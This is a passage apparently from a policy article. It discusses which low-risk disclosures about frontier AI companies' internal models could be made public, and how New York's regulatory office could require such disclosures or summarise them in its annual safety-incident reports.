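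The public could still receive more information than it does now. Charnock and colleagues identify four disclosures they think would be useful and low-risk: which bad behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from its public models', what safeguards it uses, and how much of the work on its training systems a human expert reviews. Neither American law requires a company to publish these for an unreleased model, though a general framework may touch on some of them. New York's office could add such a requirement through its rules. From 2028, it must also report each year to the governor and legislature on safety incidents, with companies' names removed, and on anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could use those reports to describe what the confidential summaries have in common, as long as it leaves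 out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.
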